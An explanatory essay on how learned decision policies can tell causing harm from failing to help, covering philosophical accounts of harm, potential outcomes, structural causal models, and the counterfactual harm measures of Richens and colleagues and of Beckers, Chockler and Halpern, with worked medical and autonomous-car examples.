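# Distinguishing causing harm from failing to help in learned decision policies

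## What is the difference between harming someone and failing to help them?

A patient with an infection takes a drug and dies. The drug may have killed a patient who would have recovered without it, or the infection may have killed a patient whom the drug failed to save. The hospital's survival figures would include one death either way, but most people would judge the doctor's part in it very differently. Medical ethics has long given weight to this difference. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point to the maxim "first, do no harm", which puts a doctor's duty not to harm patients before the duty to benefit them.

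The same question arises when a computer program chooses the treatment. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each case based on the available facts. A learned policy is one that a program has fitted to data. For example, a program might use the records of ten thousand patients to arrive at the rule "give the drug to anyone with a fever above 39 degrees". Its designers usually ask for the rule that maximises some outcome, such as the share of patients who survive. That objective does not distinguish deaths caused by the drug from deaths caused by the infection.

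### Two accounts of harm

Philosophers usually start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. "On balance" matters because someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has injured you but has probably benefited you overall. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018) gives this example and argues against the account, while calling it "probably the most widely held" one.

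Carlson grants that the account is simple, fits ordinary intuitions, and explains why death is a harm even though the dead feel nothing, since the person would otherwise have had more good life. It also appeals to statisticians because it turns harm into a comparison between two outcomes for one person, which they can try to measure. The comparison requires a default action, such as no treatment or standard care, against which to measure harm. A careless choice of default leads to odd verdicts, for example that Batman harms Robin merely by keeping golf clubs he had meant to give him, a case Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) discuss in *Doing Harm*.

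The main rival is the non-comparative account, on which to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, counts pain, early death, bodily damage and deformity as such states. She considers a surgeon who cuts open a patient to remove a swollen appendix. Without the operation the patient would have suffered worse pain and soon died, so on the comparative account the surgeon does no overall harm. Harman holds that the surgeon does harm the patient, but that the operation is permissible because the reasons for it are stronger. She prefers this description because of cases like a lax policy on radioactive waste, which might make future people ill and also change which people are born. The policy would then leave none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet it seems to harm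 them.

The non-comparative account also has awkward cases. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, describes a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points. She seems to have suffered harm, although she is still very intelligent and not badly off. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Matthew Hanser in which two people have equally dim vision, one because of an accident and the other because a surgeon partly cured their blindness. Most people would say that only the accident victim has suffered harm, and the two people's present eyesight cannot explain why.

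Johansson and Risberg observe in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that painless killing is also a problem if a "bad state" must be bad in itself, since being dead arguably isn't. Harman's version avoids this problem by judging states against a healthy life of normal length.

Under the comparative account, the test is whether the patient who died after taking the drug would have lived without it. That is very close to what people mean when they ask whether the doctor or the disease was to blame, though none of this settles which account is right.

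### Potential outcomes and the four response types

Statisticians express the same comparison using potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each available action. If the choice is whether to take a drug, a patient has two potential outcomes, *Y*₁ with the drug and *Y*₀ without it. Jerzy Neyman first formalised the idea in 1923 and Donald Rubin later named it, according to *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009). We can observe at most one of the two outcomes for any person. This is called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

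If the outcome is simply living or dying, every patient belongs to one of four response types.

| Response type | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Always survives | lives | lives |
| Never survives | dies | dies |
| Saved by treatment | dies | lives |
| Killed by treatment | lives | dies |

The names for these groups vary. *The survival-incorporated median versus the median in the survivors* (2021) calls patients whom treatment saves "protected" and those it kills "harmed." Epidemiologists often use an older set of names, which includes "doomed" for people who die with or without treatment.

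If no treatment is the default, a treatment harms "killed by treatment" patients, who would have survived without it, and fails to help "never survives" patients, who die either way. On the comparative account, a drug with no effect harms nobody, no matter how many of the people who take it die. The patient at the start took the drug and died. This rules out the other two types, but it doesn't show whether the drug harmed the patient or failed to help.

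The non-comparative account mostly agrees with this sorting, except for patients who face two threats to their lives at once. Suppose a patient has a severe allergy to the drug and an infection that would kill them within the hour. The doctor gives the drug, and it stops the patient's heart. The patient's response type is "never survives", so on the comparative account the drug did no harm in terms of survival. On Harman's account, the doctor caused an early death and therefore did harm. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In Carlson's version, one attacker breaks your nose with a fist, but if he had held back, you would have taken a worse blow from a baseball bat. The comparative account implies that the punch benefits you, which many people find plainly false.

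It is also unclear whether everyone has a definite type. The notation treats *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ as both fixed before treatment begins, so that treatment only determines which one we observe. Greenland and Robins acknowledge that this assumption has been vigorously attacked, but in their view the critics never produced a real example in which the model misled anyone. They add that the fixed outcomes can be replaced with probabilities. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the probabilistic reading as the usual one in epidemiology. On that reading, I would have been *more likely* to get wet without my umbrella.

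The philosopher Adam Wingårdh raises a related objection to the comparative account itself, in a paper announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. If he is right, the four types are an idealisation for many patients, and we could at most say how likely each type is.

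### Treatment effects

Nobody can observe a person's type, so researchers usually study averages. A treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between an action and the default, and it depends on whose outcomes are averaged.

The average treatment effect is a treatment's effect averaged over everyone. If 60 of every 100 patients would survive without a drug and 90 would survive with it, the effect is 30 percentage points.

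A subgroup effect, or conditional average treatment effect, is the same difference among patients who share some feature. The drug might add 40 points for people over seventy and 10 for everyone else. Learned policies often rely on subgroup effects because they help identify which action suits a particular patient.

The effect on the treated compares the survival of people who took the drug with what their survival would have been without it. When doctors reserve a drug for the patients who stand to gain most, this effect is larger than the average effect.

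*Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) uses an invented cohort that shows how far these can differ. Suzuki refers only to an "exposure" and an "outcome". If the exposure is a drug that 60% of people take and the outcome is death, the published figures imply the following:

| Group | Killed by the drug | Saved by the drug | Effect on the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23% | 14% | +9 points |
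| Those who took it | 25% | 20% | +5 points |
| Those who did not (had they taken it) | 20% | 5% | +15 points |

In each row, the effect is the share of people the drug kills minus the share it saves. People whose outcome is the same with or without the drug cancel out. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the general form of this identity and warns that the average can mask differences between individuals. Here the drug changes the outcome for 37% of people, killing 23% and saving 14%, but the death rate rises by only 9 points. The 23% is the harm rate, the share of people whose outcome is worse under the action than under the default.

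### Structural causal models

We need an account of how outcomes come about to say anything about a single patient. A structural causal model gives this account as a set of equations. Each equation determines one variable from its direct causes and background noise, which is everything relevant that the model does not list separately. Once the noise is fixed, the equations determine every other variable, both under the action taken and under any alternative.

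Take a made-up drug that cures every infection but kills anyone allergic to it. Two facts missing from the hospital's records make up the noise: whether the infection would be fatal if left alone (*S* = 1) and whether the patient is allergic (*G* = 1). Write *A* = 1 for taking the drug and *Y* = 1 for surviving. The outcome equation is

*Y* = (1 − *A*)(1 − *S*) + *A*(1 − *G*).

Without the drug, the patients who die are those with the fatal kind of infection, and with it, they are those who are allergic. Suppose that 40% of infections are fatal, 10% of patients are allergic, and the two are independent. Then 54% of patients survive either way, 36% would be saved by the drug, 6% would be killed by it, and 4% die either way. Giving the drug to everyone would raise survival from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points, which is the 36% it saves minus the 6% it kills.

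A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a policy's training data and the conditions in which people use the policy. The patients may change, as when a rule learned on young adults is used in a nursing home. The process that turns actions into outcomes may also change, which Richens and colleagues describe as a change to the outcome equation or to the noise that feeds into it. The equation would change if a bacterium evolved resistance to the drug. If the hospital instead moved to a region where 30% of people are allergic, only the noise would change. Treatment would then raise the survival rate by only 10 percentage points, and the share of patients it kills would rise from 6% to 18%.

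### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into a hierarchy of three levels, and the made-up drug can illustrate all three.

At the lowest level, we observe how patients who took the drug fare compared with patients who did not. Suppose doctors can recognise a fatal infection at the bedside and treat only the patients who have one. Then 90% of treated patients survive, as do all untreated patients. The drug looks dangerous in the records only because the untreated patients were never in danger.

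The next level concerns the effects of actions, such as what the survival rate would be if everyone took the drug or if nobody did. To calculate these rates in the model, we replace the doctors' rule by setting *A* to 1 or to 0 for every patient and leave the outcome equation unchanged. This gives survival rates of 90% with the drug and 60% without it. A randomised trial estimates the same two rates without a model because it assigns the drug at random, so the severity of the infection doesn't affect who takes it.

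Questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as the one about the dead patient, are at the top. Suppose this patient took the drug in such a trial. The first step is to use what happened to narrow down the noise. In this model, a treated patient who dies must be allergic, but there is still a 40% chance that the infection was also a fatal one. The next step is to set *A* to 0 for the same patient, keeping the noise as it was, which gives a 60% chance that the patient would have lived.

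This number is a version of what Richens and colleagues, following Pearl, call the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the action that preceded it. It also depends on how the patient came to take the drug. If the doctors had been treating only fatal infections, the chance would be zero, since every patient would have died without the drug. Unlike the survival rates, the 60% chance also depends on the outcome equation. A trial could confirm that 90% of patients live with the drug and 60% live without it, but no patient in the trial both takes the drug and goes without.

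## Why can survival rates not tell a harmful action from an unhelpful one?

Two treatments can have identical trial results even though one of them kills people who would have lived without it. In an example constructed by Richens and colleagues, half of the patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

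Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients. Treatment 1 cures 60%, and half of the remaining 40% survive on their own, which adds the other 20%. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after taking it would have lived without it. They don't cite a study of doctors' choices, though the preference is understandable.

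### Who lives and who dies

To count the people each treatment harms, we need every patient's outcome under all three options. Richens and colleagues supply a structural causal model in which three hidden factors, which might be genetic, settle what happens to a patient:

- *R* = 1 if the patient is robust to the disease and would recover without treatment (50% of patients).
- *Q* = 1 if the patient is resistant to treatment 1 (40%).
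- *G* = 1 if the patient is allergic to treatment 2 (20%).

The factors are independent, so a robust patient is as likely to be allergic as anyone else. If *Y*₀, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the outcomes with no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2, and 1 stands for survival, then:

*Y*₀ = *R*

*Y*₁ = 1 − (1 − *R*)*Q*

*Y*₂ = 1 − *G*

No treatment is the default, and untreated patients survive if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 die only if they are resistant to it and not robust. Patients on treatment 2 die only if they are allergic. Multiplying the shares gives the size of each response type. For example, robust patients with the allergy make up 50% × 20% = 10% of the total, and treatment 2 kills them.

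| Response type | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always survives | 50% | 40% |
| Saved by treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Killed by treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Never survives | 20% | 10% |
| **Survival rate** | **80%** | **80%** |

These shares differ from the rates in the original description. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients but saves only 30%, because half of the people it cures would have recovered anyway. Treatment 2 gives 20% of patients a fatal allergic reaction, but half of them would have died of the disease without it, so its harm rate on the comparative account is 10%.

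The other 10% are cases of preemption, in which the drug kills a patient before the disease can. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) count the whole 20% as harmed because the drug actually causes all of those deaths. They also compare each treatment with every available alternative, whereas Richens and colleagues compare it only with no treatment. They therefore find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, those who die after taking it but whom treatment 2 would have cured (80% of 20%). Treatment 1 does less harm in both analyses, but the amounts differ, and neither set of figures follows from the survival rates.

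### Why the averages agree

A trial of all three options would show survival rates of 50% with no treatment and 80% with either drug, so the average treatment effect is 30 percentage points for both drugs. Penalising risk doesn't distinguish them either, because when the outcome is just life or death, the survival rate determines its whole distribution, including the variance, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both drugs.

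A policy trained to maximise survival could therefore give everyone treatment 1 or give everyone treatment 2. If only 19% of patients were allergic, treatment 2 would have a survival rate of 81%, and the policy would choose it even though it is the more harmful drug. One more patient in every hundred would survive than under treatment 1, but of every hundred patients, treatment 2 would kill 9.5 who would have lived without it.

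Better records could solve the problem in this example. Suppose a blood test shows which patients are robust. Treatment 2 lowers the survival rate of robust patients from 100% to 80% and raises that of everyone else from 0% to 80%. A policy that maximises survival would withhold treatment 2 from robust patients and give it to the rest, only 60% of whom would survive on treatment 1. Overall survival would rise to 90%, and the policy would kill nobody who would have lived untreated. Average survival rates fail to reveal harm only when the records lack the facts that separate the people a drug saves from the people it kills. But doctors rarely have a test that shows who would recover untreated.

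### The effect of treatment on the treated

The effect on the treated seems better suited to detecting harm, because it depends on what would have happened to the people who took a treatment if they had not taken it. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, give the example of a patient who agreed to a painful dose of serum and wonders what his chances would have been on a lower one. They also describe a policy maker who wants to know what the graduates of a job-training programme would have earned without it. People who enrol have special needs and qualifications, so comparing the graduates with the general population would not show this.

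Shpitser and Pearl call this effect a counterfactual quantity, while Richens and colleagues list it among "factual outcome statistics". The formula shows why both descriptions make sense. For patients who took treatment *a*, the effect is

*E*[*Yₐ* − *Y*₀ | *A* = *a*],

where *E* stands for an average and the bar restricts it to patients whose actual treatment *A* was *a*. *Y*₀ is counterfactual here, since none of these patients went untreated. However, the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the formula equals

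*E*[*Yₐ* | *A* = *a*] − *E*[*Y*₀ | *A* = *a*].

The first term is the survival rate of the treated patients, which is 0.8 for either drug. The second is the survival rate the same patients would have had without treatment. In a randomised trial, the treated patients are like everyone else, so this rate is 0.5. The effect on the treated is therefore 0.3 for both drugs.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the second term even when doctors choose who gets the drug. Shpitser and Pearl show how to do this if the records contain enough background facts to account for any common causes of treatment and outcome. Researchers find the survival rate of untreated patients with each combination of facts, then average these rates, weighting each by how common that combination is among treated patients.

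This method shows how many treated patients would have survived untreated, but not which ones. The patients who would have survived without treatment 2 may or may not be among those who survive with it. The way potential outcomes go together in the same person is called their coupling, and we lose this information when we average the two outcomes separately. Both treatments raise the survival rate by 0.3, but treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and kills none, while treatment 2 saves 40% and kills 10%. The increase is the same because the deaths treatment 2 causes cancel against the extra lives it saves, as in Suzuki's invented cohort.

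The harm rate of 10% assumes that the allergy is independent of robustness. If 20% of patients are still allergic but only robust patients have the allergy, treatment 2 kills 20% of all patients and saves 50%. If only patients who would have died anyway have it, treatment 2 kills nobody who would have lived and saves 30%. The survival rates and the effect on the treated are the same in both cases, and the trial results are compatible with any harm rate from 0% to 20%.

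Half of the patients who die after treatment 2 would have lived without it, compared with none of those who die after treatment 1. These figures depend on the coupling between each patient's outcomes with and without treatment, so survival rates alone don't determine them.

### Formulas for harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues turn this kind of question into a measure of harm. They begin with a utility function, *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*), which is a number for how good outcome *y* is for a person in context *x* after action *a*. The context is whatever the policy knows about the case. If 0 is the default action, the counterfactual harm of action *a*, once we know the outcome, is

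*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*Y*₀ = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(0, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}.

The sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the person might have had under the default action. Each term multiplies the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, by the utility the person would have gained from it. The "max" sets the term to zero when the person would have been no better off. The formula for benefit reverses the subtraction:

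*b*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*Y*₀ = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) − *U*(0, *x*, *y*′)}.

Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so the harm is 0.5. A patient who survives is not harmed. Since 20% of patients die, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is also the harm rate. Half of the patients who survive treatment 2 would have died untreated, so its expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For treatment 1, 37.5% of survivors would have died untreated, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, and the expected harm is 0.

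The formulas also cover outcomes that come in degrees. If utility is measured in years of life, a drug that shortens a patient's life from ten years to eight does two years of harm.

### Gains in utility equal benefit minus harm

Harm and benefit have a simple relationship to expected utility, the average utility that an action produces. Let *D* be the difference an action makes to one person:

*D* = *U*(*a*, *x*, *Yₐ*) − *U*(0, *x*, *Y*₀).

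If *D* is positive, the person receives a benefit of *D* and no harm. If it is negative, the person suffers a harm of −*D* and receives no benefit. In both cases, benefit minus harm equals *D*:

max{0, *D*} − max{0, −*D*} = *D*.

Averaging over everyone in context *x* gives the identity that Richens and colleagues prove as their first theorem:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of *a* − expected utility of the default.

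This derivation assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Without that assumption, the same steps still work for the people who actually received *a*, but the right-hand side becomes the effect on the treated, measured in utility. Either way, the right-hand side needs only two separate averages. We need the coupling to calculate the benefit or the harm individually, but not the difference between them.

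Researchers who disagree about how to use counterfactuals in medicine accept the same equation. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, want doctors to consider the probability of harm, and derive the equation for yes-or-no outcomes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue for decisions based on average effects but give the same equation. Beckers and colleagues reject much of Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, but describe the theorem as a generalisation of the equation.

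The identity also holds if chance plays a part in each patient's outcome, although the amount of harm can change. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies models in which an outcome remains partly random even after all its causes are fixed. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, with or without a useless drug. In this framework, the two potential outcomes are like separate coin tosses, so the drug harms 25% of patients and benefits another 25%. If each patient instead has a fixed response type and the drug changes nobody's outcome, it harms nobody. The average effect is zero in both cases.

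Maximising expected utility gives no reason to avoid harm that comes with an equal benefit, because an action with *K* more expected benefit and *K* more expected harm than another has the same expected utility. For example, treatment 2 saves 10% more patients than treatment 1 but also kills 10% more. Richens and colleagues call an action like treatment 2 strictly harmful, because an alternative offers at least the same expected utility with less expected harm.

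Expected survival leaves out a distinction that matters to anyone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Someone who thinks only the number of survivors matters won't see this as a defect.

### Scores that include what would have happened

A designer might try to fix the problem by scoring decisions on what would have happened as well as what did. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) worked out when researchers can use such a score without knowing the coupling. The key property is additivity, which means that the score is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome, plus a term that is the same whatever the decision.

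For example, suppose a doctor either gives a drug or withholds it. The doctor loses one point if the patient dies, and *r* points if the patient would have lived under the option not chosen. The total loss is

1 − *Y*(chosen) + *r* × *Y*(other).

This includes a counterfactual outcome, but it ranks decisions exactly as survival does. The sum *Y*(chosen) + *Y*(other) is the same whichever option the doctor picks. If we call it *T*, the loss becomes

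1 + *rT* − (1 + *r*) × *Y*(chosen).

The doctor can affect only the last term, so the way to minimise the average loss is to maximise survival.

Koch and Imai prove that with two options, every additive score ranks policies the same way as some ordinary score based on the actual outcome. With three or more options, an additive score can rank policies in ways that no ordinary score can. Their example is a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee, and who regrets a harsh decision if a more lenient one would also have prevented a crime. Even then, an additive score can separate the two treatments only if it contains a rule that treats one differently from the other, because the treatments have the same survival rates.

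A score that counts killing a patient as worse than failing to save one is not additive, because whether a drug killed someone depends on two potential outcomes together. Koch and Imai also prove that only additive scores always let researchers compare policies without knowing the coupling. Their result assumes that, given the recorded facts, treatment doesn't depend on the potential outcomes and every option has some chance of being chosen. A randomised trial meets both conditions, so even perfect trial data would not be enough to compare policies by a score that gives extra weight to killing.

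### Scoring deaths under treatment 2 as worse

Richens and colleagues consider an obvious fix, which is to penalize deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1. The resulting score is still a factual objective, meaning that it depends only on the context, the action taken and the outcome, so a program could calculate it from ordinary hospital records.

The repair works in this example. Suppose a survivor scores 1, a patient who dies after treatment 1 scores 0, and a patient who dies after treatment 2 scores −0.5. Treatment 1 then averages 0.8 and treatment 2 averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the policy chooses treatment 1. The half-point penalty also makes sense. Half of the patients who die after treatment 2 would have lived, so the penalty amounts to deducting one extra point for each death the drug causes on the comparative account.

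But the designer would already have to know how the drugs work to choose that penalty. The trial results give no reason to penalise treatment 2 more than treatment 1. Suppose the designer is wrong, and the allergy affects 16% of patients, all of whom would have died anyway. Treatment 2 then has a survival rate of 84% and kills nobody who would have lived untreated. With the half-point penalty, its score is 0.84 − 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.76, which is still below 0.8, so the policy chooses treatment 1. Four more patients in every hundred die than under treatment 2, and the penalty has prevented no harm relative to no treatment.

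Recording the cause of death would partly help. Doctors may recognise a fatal allergic reaction, and a score could penalise those deaths without naming either treatment. This would distinguish the two drugs in the original example, but it would count all of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 2, including the half who would have died of the disease anyway. It would also miss a drug that kills by making an ordinary heart attack more likely, because no individual death could be traced to the drug.

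One could also learn the score from people's feedback, which might reflect their aversion to harm even if nobody writes it down as a rule. Clinicians who have seen patients react badly to treatment 2 might give its deaths lower marks. The score would then reflect their beliefs about how the drug works. Those beliefs may be correct for the patients they have treated, but Richens and colleagues prove that any factual objective can lead to harmful policies after some change in how outcomes come about.

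## Harmful compared with what?

Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients compared with no treatment, but 16% compared with treatment 1. The second figure is higher because treatment 1 would also have saved some allergic patients whom the disease would have killed without treatment. Only the default action differs between the two comparisons.

### Omissions

The choice of default matters most when someone does nothing. Suppose Alice has golf clubs that Bob would like, and she doesn't give them to him. Richens and colleagues model this with a single equation, in which Bob has clubs if and only if Alice gives him some. If Alice is only an acquaintance, the natural default is that she keeps them. Her action then matches the default, so the harm is zero and she has merely failed to benefit Bob.

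Now suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid. The natural default is for her to hand over the clubs. If having clubs is worth 1 to Bob and lacking them is worth 0, she harms him by 1 if she keeps them. The equation, Bob's preferences and Alice's action are the same in both stories. Only her obligation to Bob differs, and the causal model doesn't include it.

Whether a patient's death without treatment counts as harm also depends on the default. If a bystander with no duty of care walks past, the default is no treatment, so the bystander does no harm. Richens and colleagues add that failing to benefit someone can also be morally reprehensible. If a doctor leaves the patient untreated when the guidelines call for treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. That treatment would have cured 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the harm in each such death is 0.6. Half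 of all untreated patients die, so the expected harm of withholding treatment 1 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Richens and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. They liken "was this treatment harmful?" to "was this treatment effective?", which also has no answer until we know what to compare the treatment with. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because a researcher can compare a drug with a placebo without deciding what anyone owes the patients, whereas the clerk's default depends on what she owes Bob. It would therefore be circular to work out her obligations from the harm she did.

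### Preemption and path-specific harm

A sensible default doesn't solve the problem of preemption. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. The obvious default is that Alice doesn't rob him. Bob would then lose his clubs to Eve anyway, so by this comparison Alice's theft does no harm, although most people would say that it does.

Richens and colleagues respond with path-specific harm, which counts only an action's effects through chosen causal routes. Alice's theft takes Bob's clubs, but it also stops Eve from taking them. If we count only the first effect, the theft leaves him worse off by a set of clubs.

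The calculation works like any other counterfactual, except that when we switch the action to the default, we let the change spread only along the chosen routes. Along every other route, variables respond as though the action had stayed the same. If *g* is the set of chosen routes and *Y*₀,*g* is the outcome that results, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*; *g*) = Σ *P*(*Y*₀,*g* = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(0, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}.

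This is the earlier formula for harm with a different counterfactual outcome. The result is the total harm if *g* includes every route, and the direct harm if *g* includes only the route that bypasses other events, such as Eve's decision. To calculate the direct harm, we remove Alice's theft but keep fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob. Bob then keeps his clubs, so the direct harm is 1, although the total harm is 0.

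The distinction is also useful in medicine. Richens and colleagues imagine a trial in which patients who don't receive a drug get additional care instead. The difference in outcomes between the two groups is the drug's total benefit, which is smaller than its direct benefit because treated patients miss out on the extra care. Someone who asks how beneficial the drug is probably wants to know the direct benefit, which excludes the effect of losing that care.

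Measuring path-specific harm could also change the figures for treatment 2. Suppose the model records death from an allergic reaction separately from death from the disease. None of the allergic patients who took treatment 2 died of the disease, because the drug killed them first. If we remove the reaction but still assume that they don't die of the disease, they all survive. The direct harm is then 20%, compared with a total harm of 10%.

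### Two stories with the same causal model

The designer still has to decide which routes to count, and two more stories from Richens and colleagues show why this is hard. In the first, Bob has two dollars. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a more effective thief, is about to take both. Alice steals one dollar before Eve can act, and Bob's reaction makes a second robbery impossible. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can shoot Bob so that he dies painlessly.

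Philosophers call cases like these "preventing worse". The same equations describe both, with Bob's utility running from 0 to 2:

| | What happened | Alice does nothing and Eve acts | Alice does nothing and Eve still holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Bob has $1 | Bob has $0 | Bob has $2 |
| Shooting | Bob dies painlessly | Bob dies under torture | Bob lives |
| Bob's utility | 1 | 0 | 2 |

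Total harm compares the first column of outcomes with the second. It is zero in both stories, since Bob would have been worse off if Alice had done nothing. Direct harm compares the first column with the third, and it is 1 in both. Yet the thief seems to have harmed Bob, while the person who fired the merciful shot seems not to have. So either measure gives the wrong answer in one of the stories.

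Richens and colleagues conclude that we ask different questions about the theft and the shooting. We want to know the direct harm of the theft, because Alice took Bob's dollar regardless of what Eve would have done, but the total harm of the shooting, because Alice fired in order to stop Eve. They don't think "did Alice harm Bob?" has a single answer, and they accept that the shooting also did direct harm. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to attribute harm to someone who caused it directly than to someone who caused it as a side effect.

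This explains the two intuitions, but it relies on Alice's reasons for acting, which aren't in the model. The designer of a learned policy can't get such reasons from the policy, so they would have to decide in advance which effects on other people's behaviour should count. Under a different decision, the same action could count as harmless instead of harmful.

### A definition based on actual causes

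Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition that doesn't require anyone to choose causal routes. They replace the default action with a default utility, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility is below the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

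"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without the action. It fails in cases of preemption, because Bob would have lost his clubs without Alice. Beckers and colleagues use a test of actual causation that Halpern had developed earlier, which works as follows:

1. Check that the action and the outcome both occurred.
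2. Choose any set of other variables and freeze them at the values they actually had. The set can be empty.
3. Replace the action with an alternative and let everything else respond.
4. If the outcome changes for at least one alternative and one choice of frozen variables, the action is an actual cause.

A further condition excludes irrelevant details when a cause combines several events. If no variables are frozen, the definition reduces to the but-for test. In the story of the two robbers, we can freeze the fact that Eve did not rob Bob. Bob would then have kept his clubs without Alice's theft, so the theft is an actual cause of his loss. Freezing a variable has much the same effect as excluding a causal route. But Richens and colleagues let the user pick the routes, whereas under this definition an action is a cause if the outcome would change without it with at least one set of variables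 frozen.

The default utility helps determine whether an omission counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, waiters usually receive tips and depend on them, so the default is the utility of getting one, and the customer harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the waiter's utility is not below the default, and the customer does no harm. The second condition is needed because the default may be impossible to achieve. A patient with an incurable disease is worse off than a healthy person even after a successful operation, but the operation did not harm them if no alternative would have been better.

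### The car that steers into a fence

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to an autonomous car that detects a stationary car on the highway. Bob, the autonomous car's driver, would need ten seconds to respond to a warning, but the cars would collide in eight. The autonomous car steers into a safety fence, and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

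Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and that the default is 1. Hitting the fence leaves him below the default, which meets the first condition. For the second, we hold fixed the fact that his car did not hit the stationary car. If his car also hadn't steered into the fence, Bob would have been unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury, so both conditions are met and his car harmed him.

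This sounds unfair to the manufacturer, since the frozen scenario could never have happened. Beckers and colleagues therefore add the notion of strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have left the person worse off when nothing is frozen. Doing nothing would have led to the worse crash, so steering into the fence was harmful but not strictly harmful, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. (This use of "strictly" has nothing to do with the strictly harmful actions of Richens and colleagues.)

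Bob disagrees. He claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without being hurt. If he is right, alerting him was an alternative that would have left him unhurt with nothing frozen, and the car did strictly harm him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about what Bob could have done in eight seconds, but it doesn't settle the argument.

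The same disagreement appears under Richens and colleagues' measure as a choice between comparisons:

| Comparison | Bob's utility in the comparison | Harm of steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, counting every effect | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing, but the worse crash still doesn't happen | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alert Bob, if he is right about his driving | 1 | 0.5 |

### The dispute between the two groups

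Beckers and colleagues first object that, on Richens and colleagues' account, the default action never does any harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the usual medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient. But prescribing the usual medicine is the obvious default, so the harm is zero on this account. Beckers and colleagues' other main objection is that the choice of causal routes gives users too much freedom to tailor the result.

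Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and needn't be what the doctor ought to have done. Any action is harmless compared with itself, just as any drug has no effect compared with itself. We can compare the usual medicine with no treatment to find out whether it harmed the patient. They defend the choice of routes similarly, pointing out that researchers who study path-specific effects also have to say which routes they mean.

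They then offer a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank and two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so at most the officer seems to have failed to help him. But the test of actual causation lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If the officer had then attempted a rescue, the second sharpshooter would not have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. Staying on the bank was therefore an actual cause of the death. The default utility must also be higher than the utility of dying, since otherwise the sharpshooter did no harm either. So the officer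 harmed the soldier on this definition, although both the total and the direct harm of his decision are zero on Richens and colleagues' measure.

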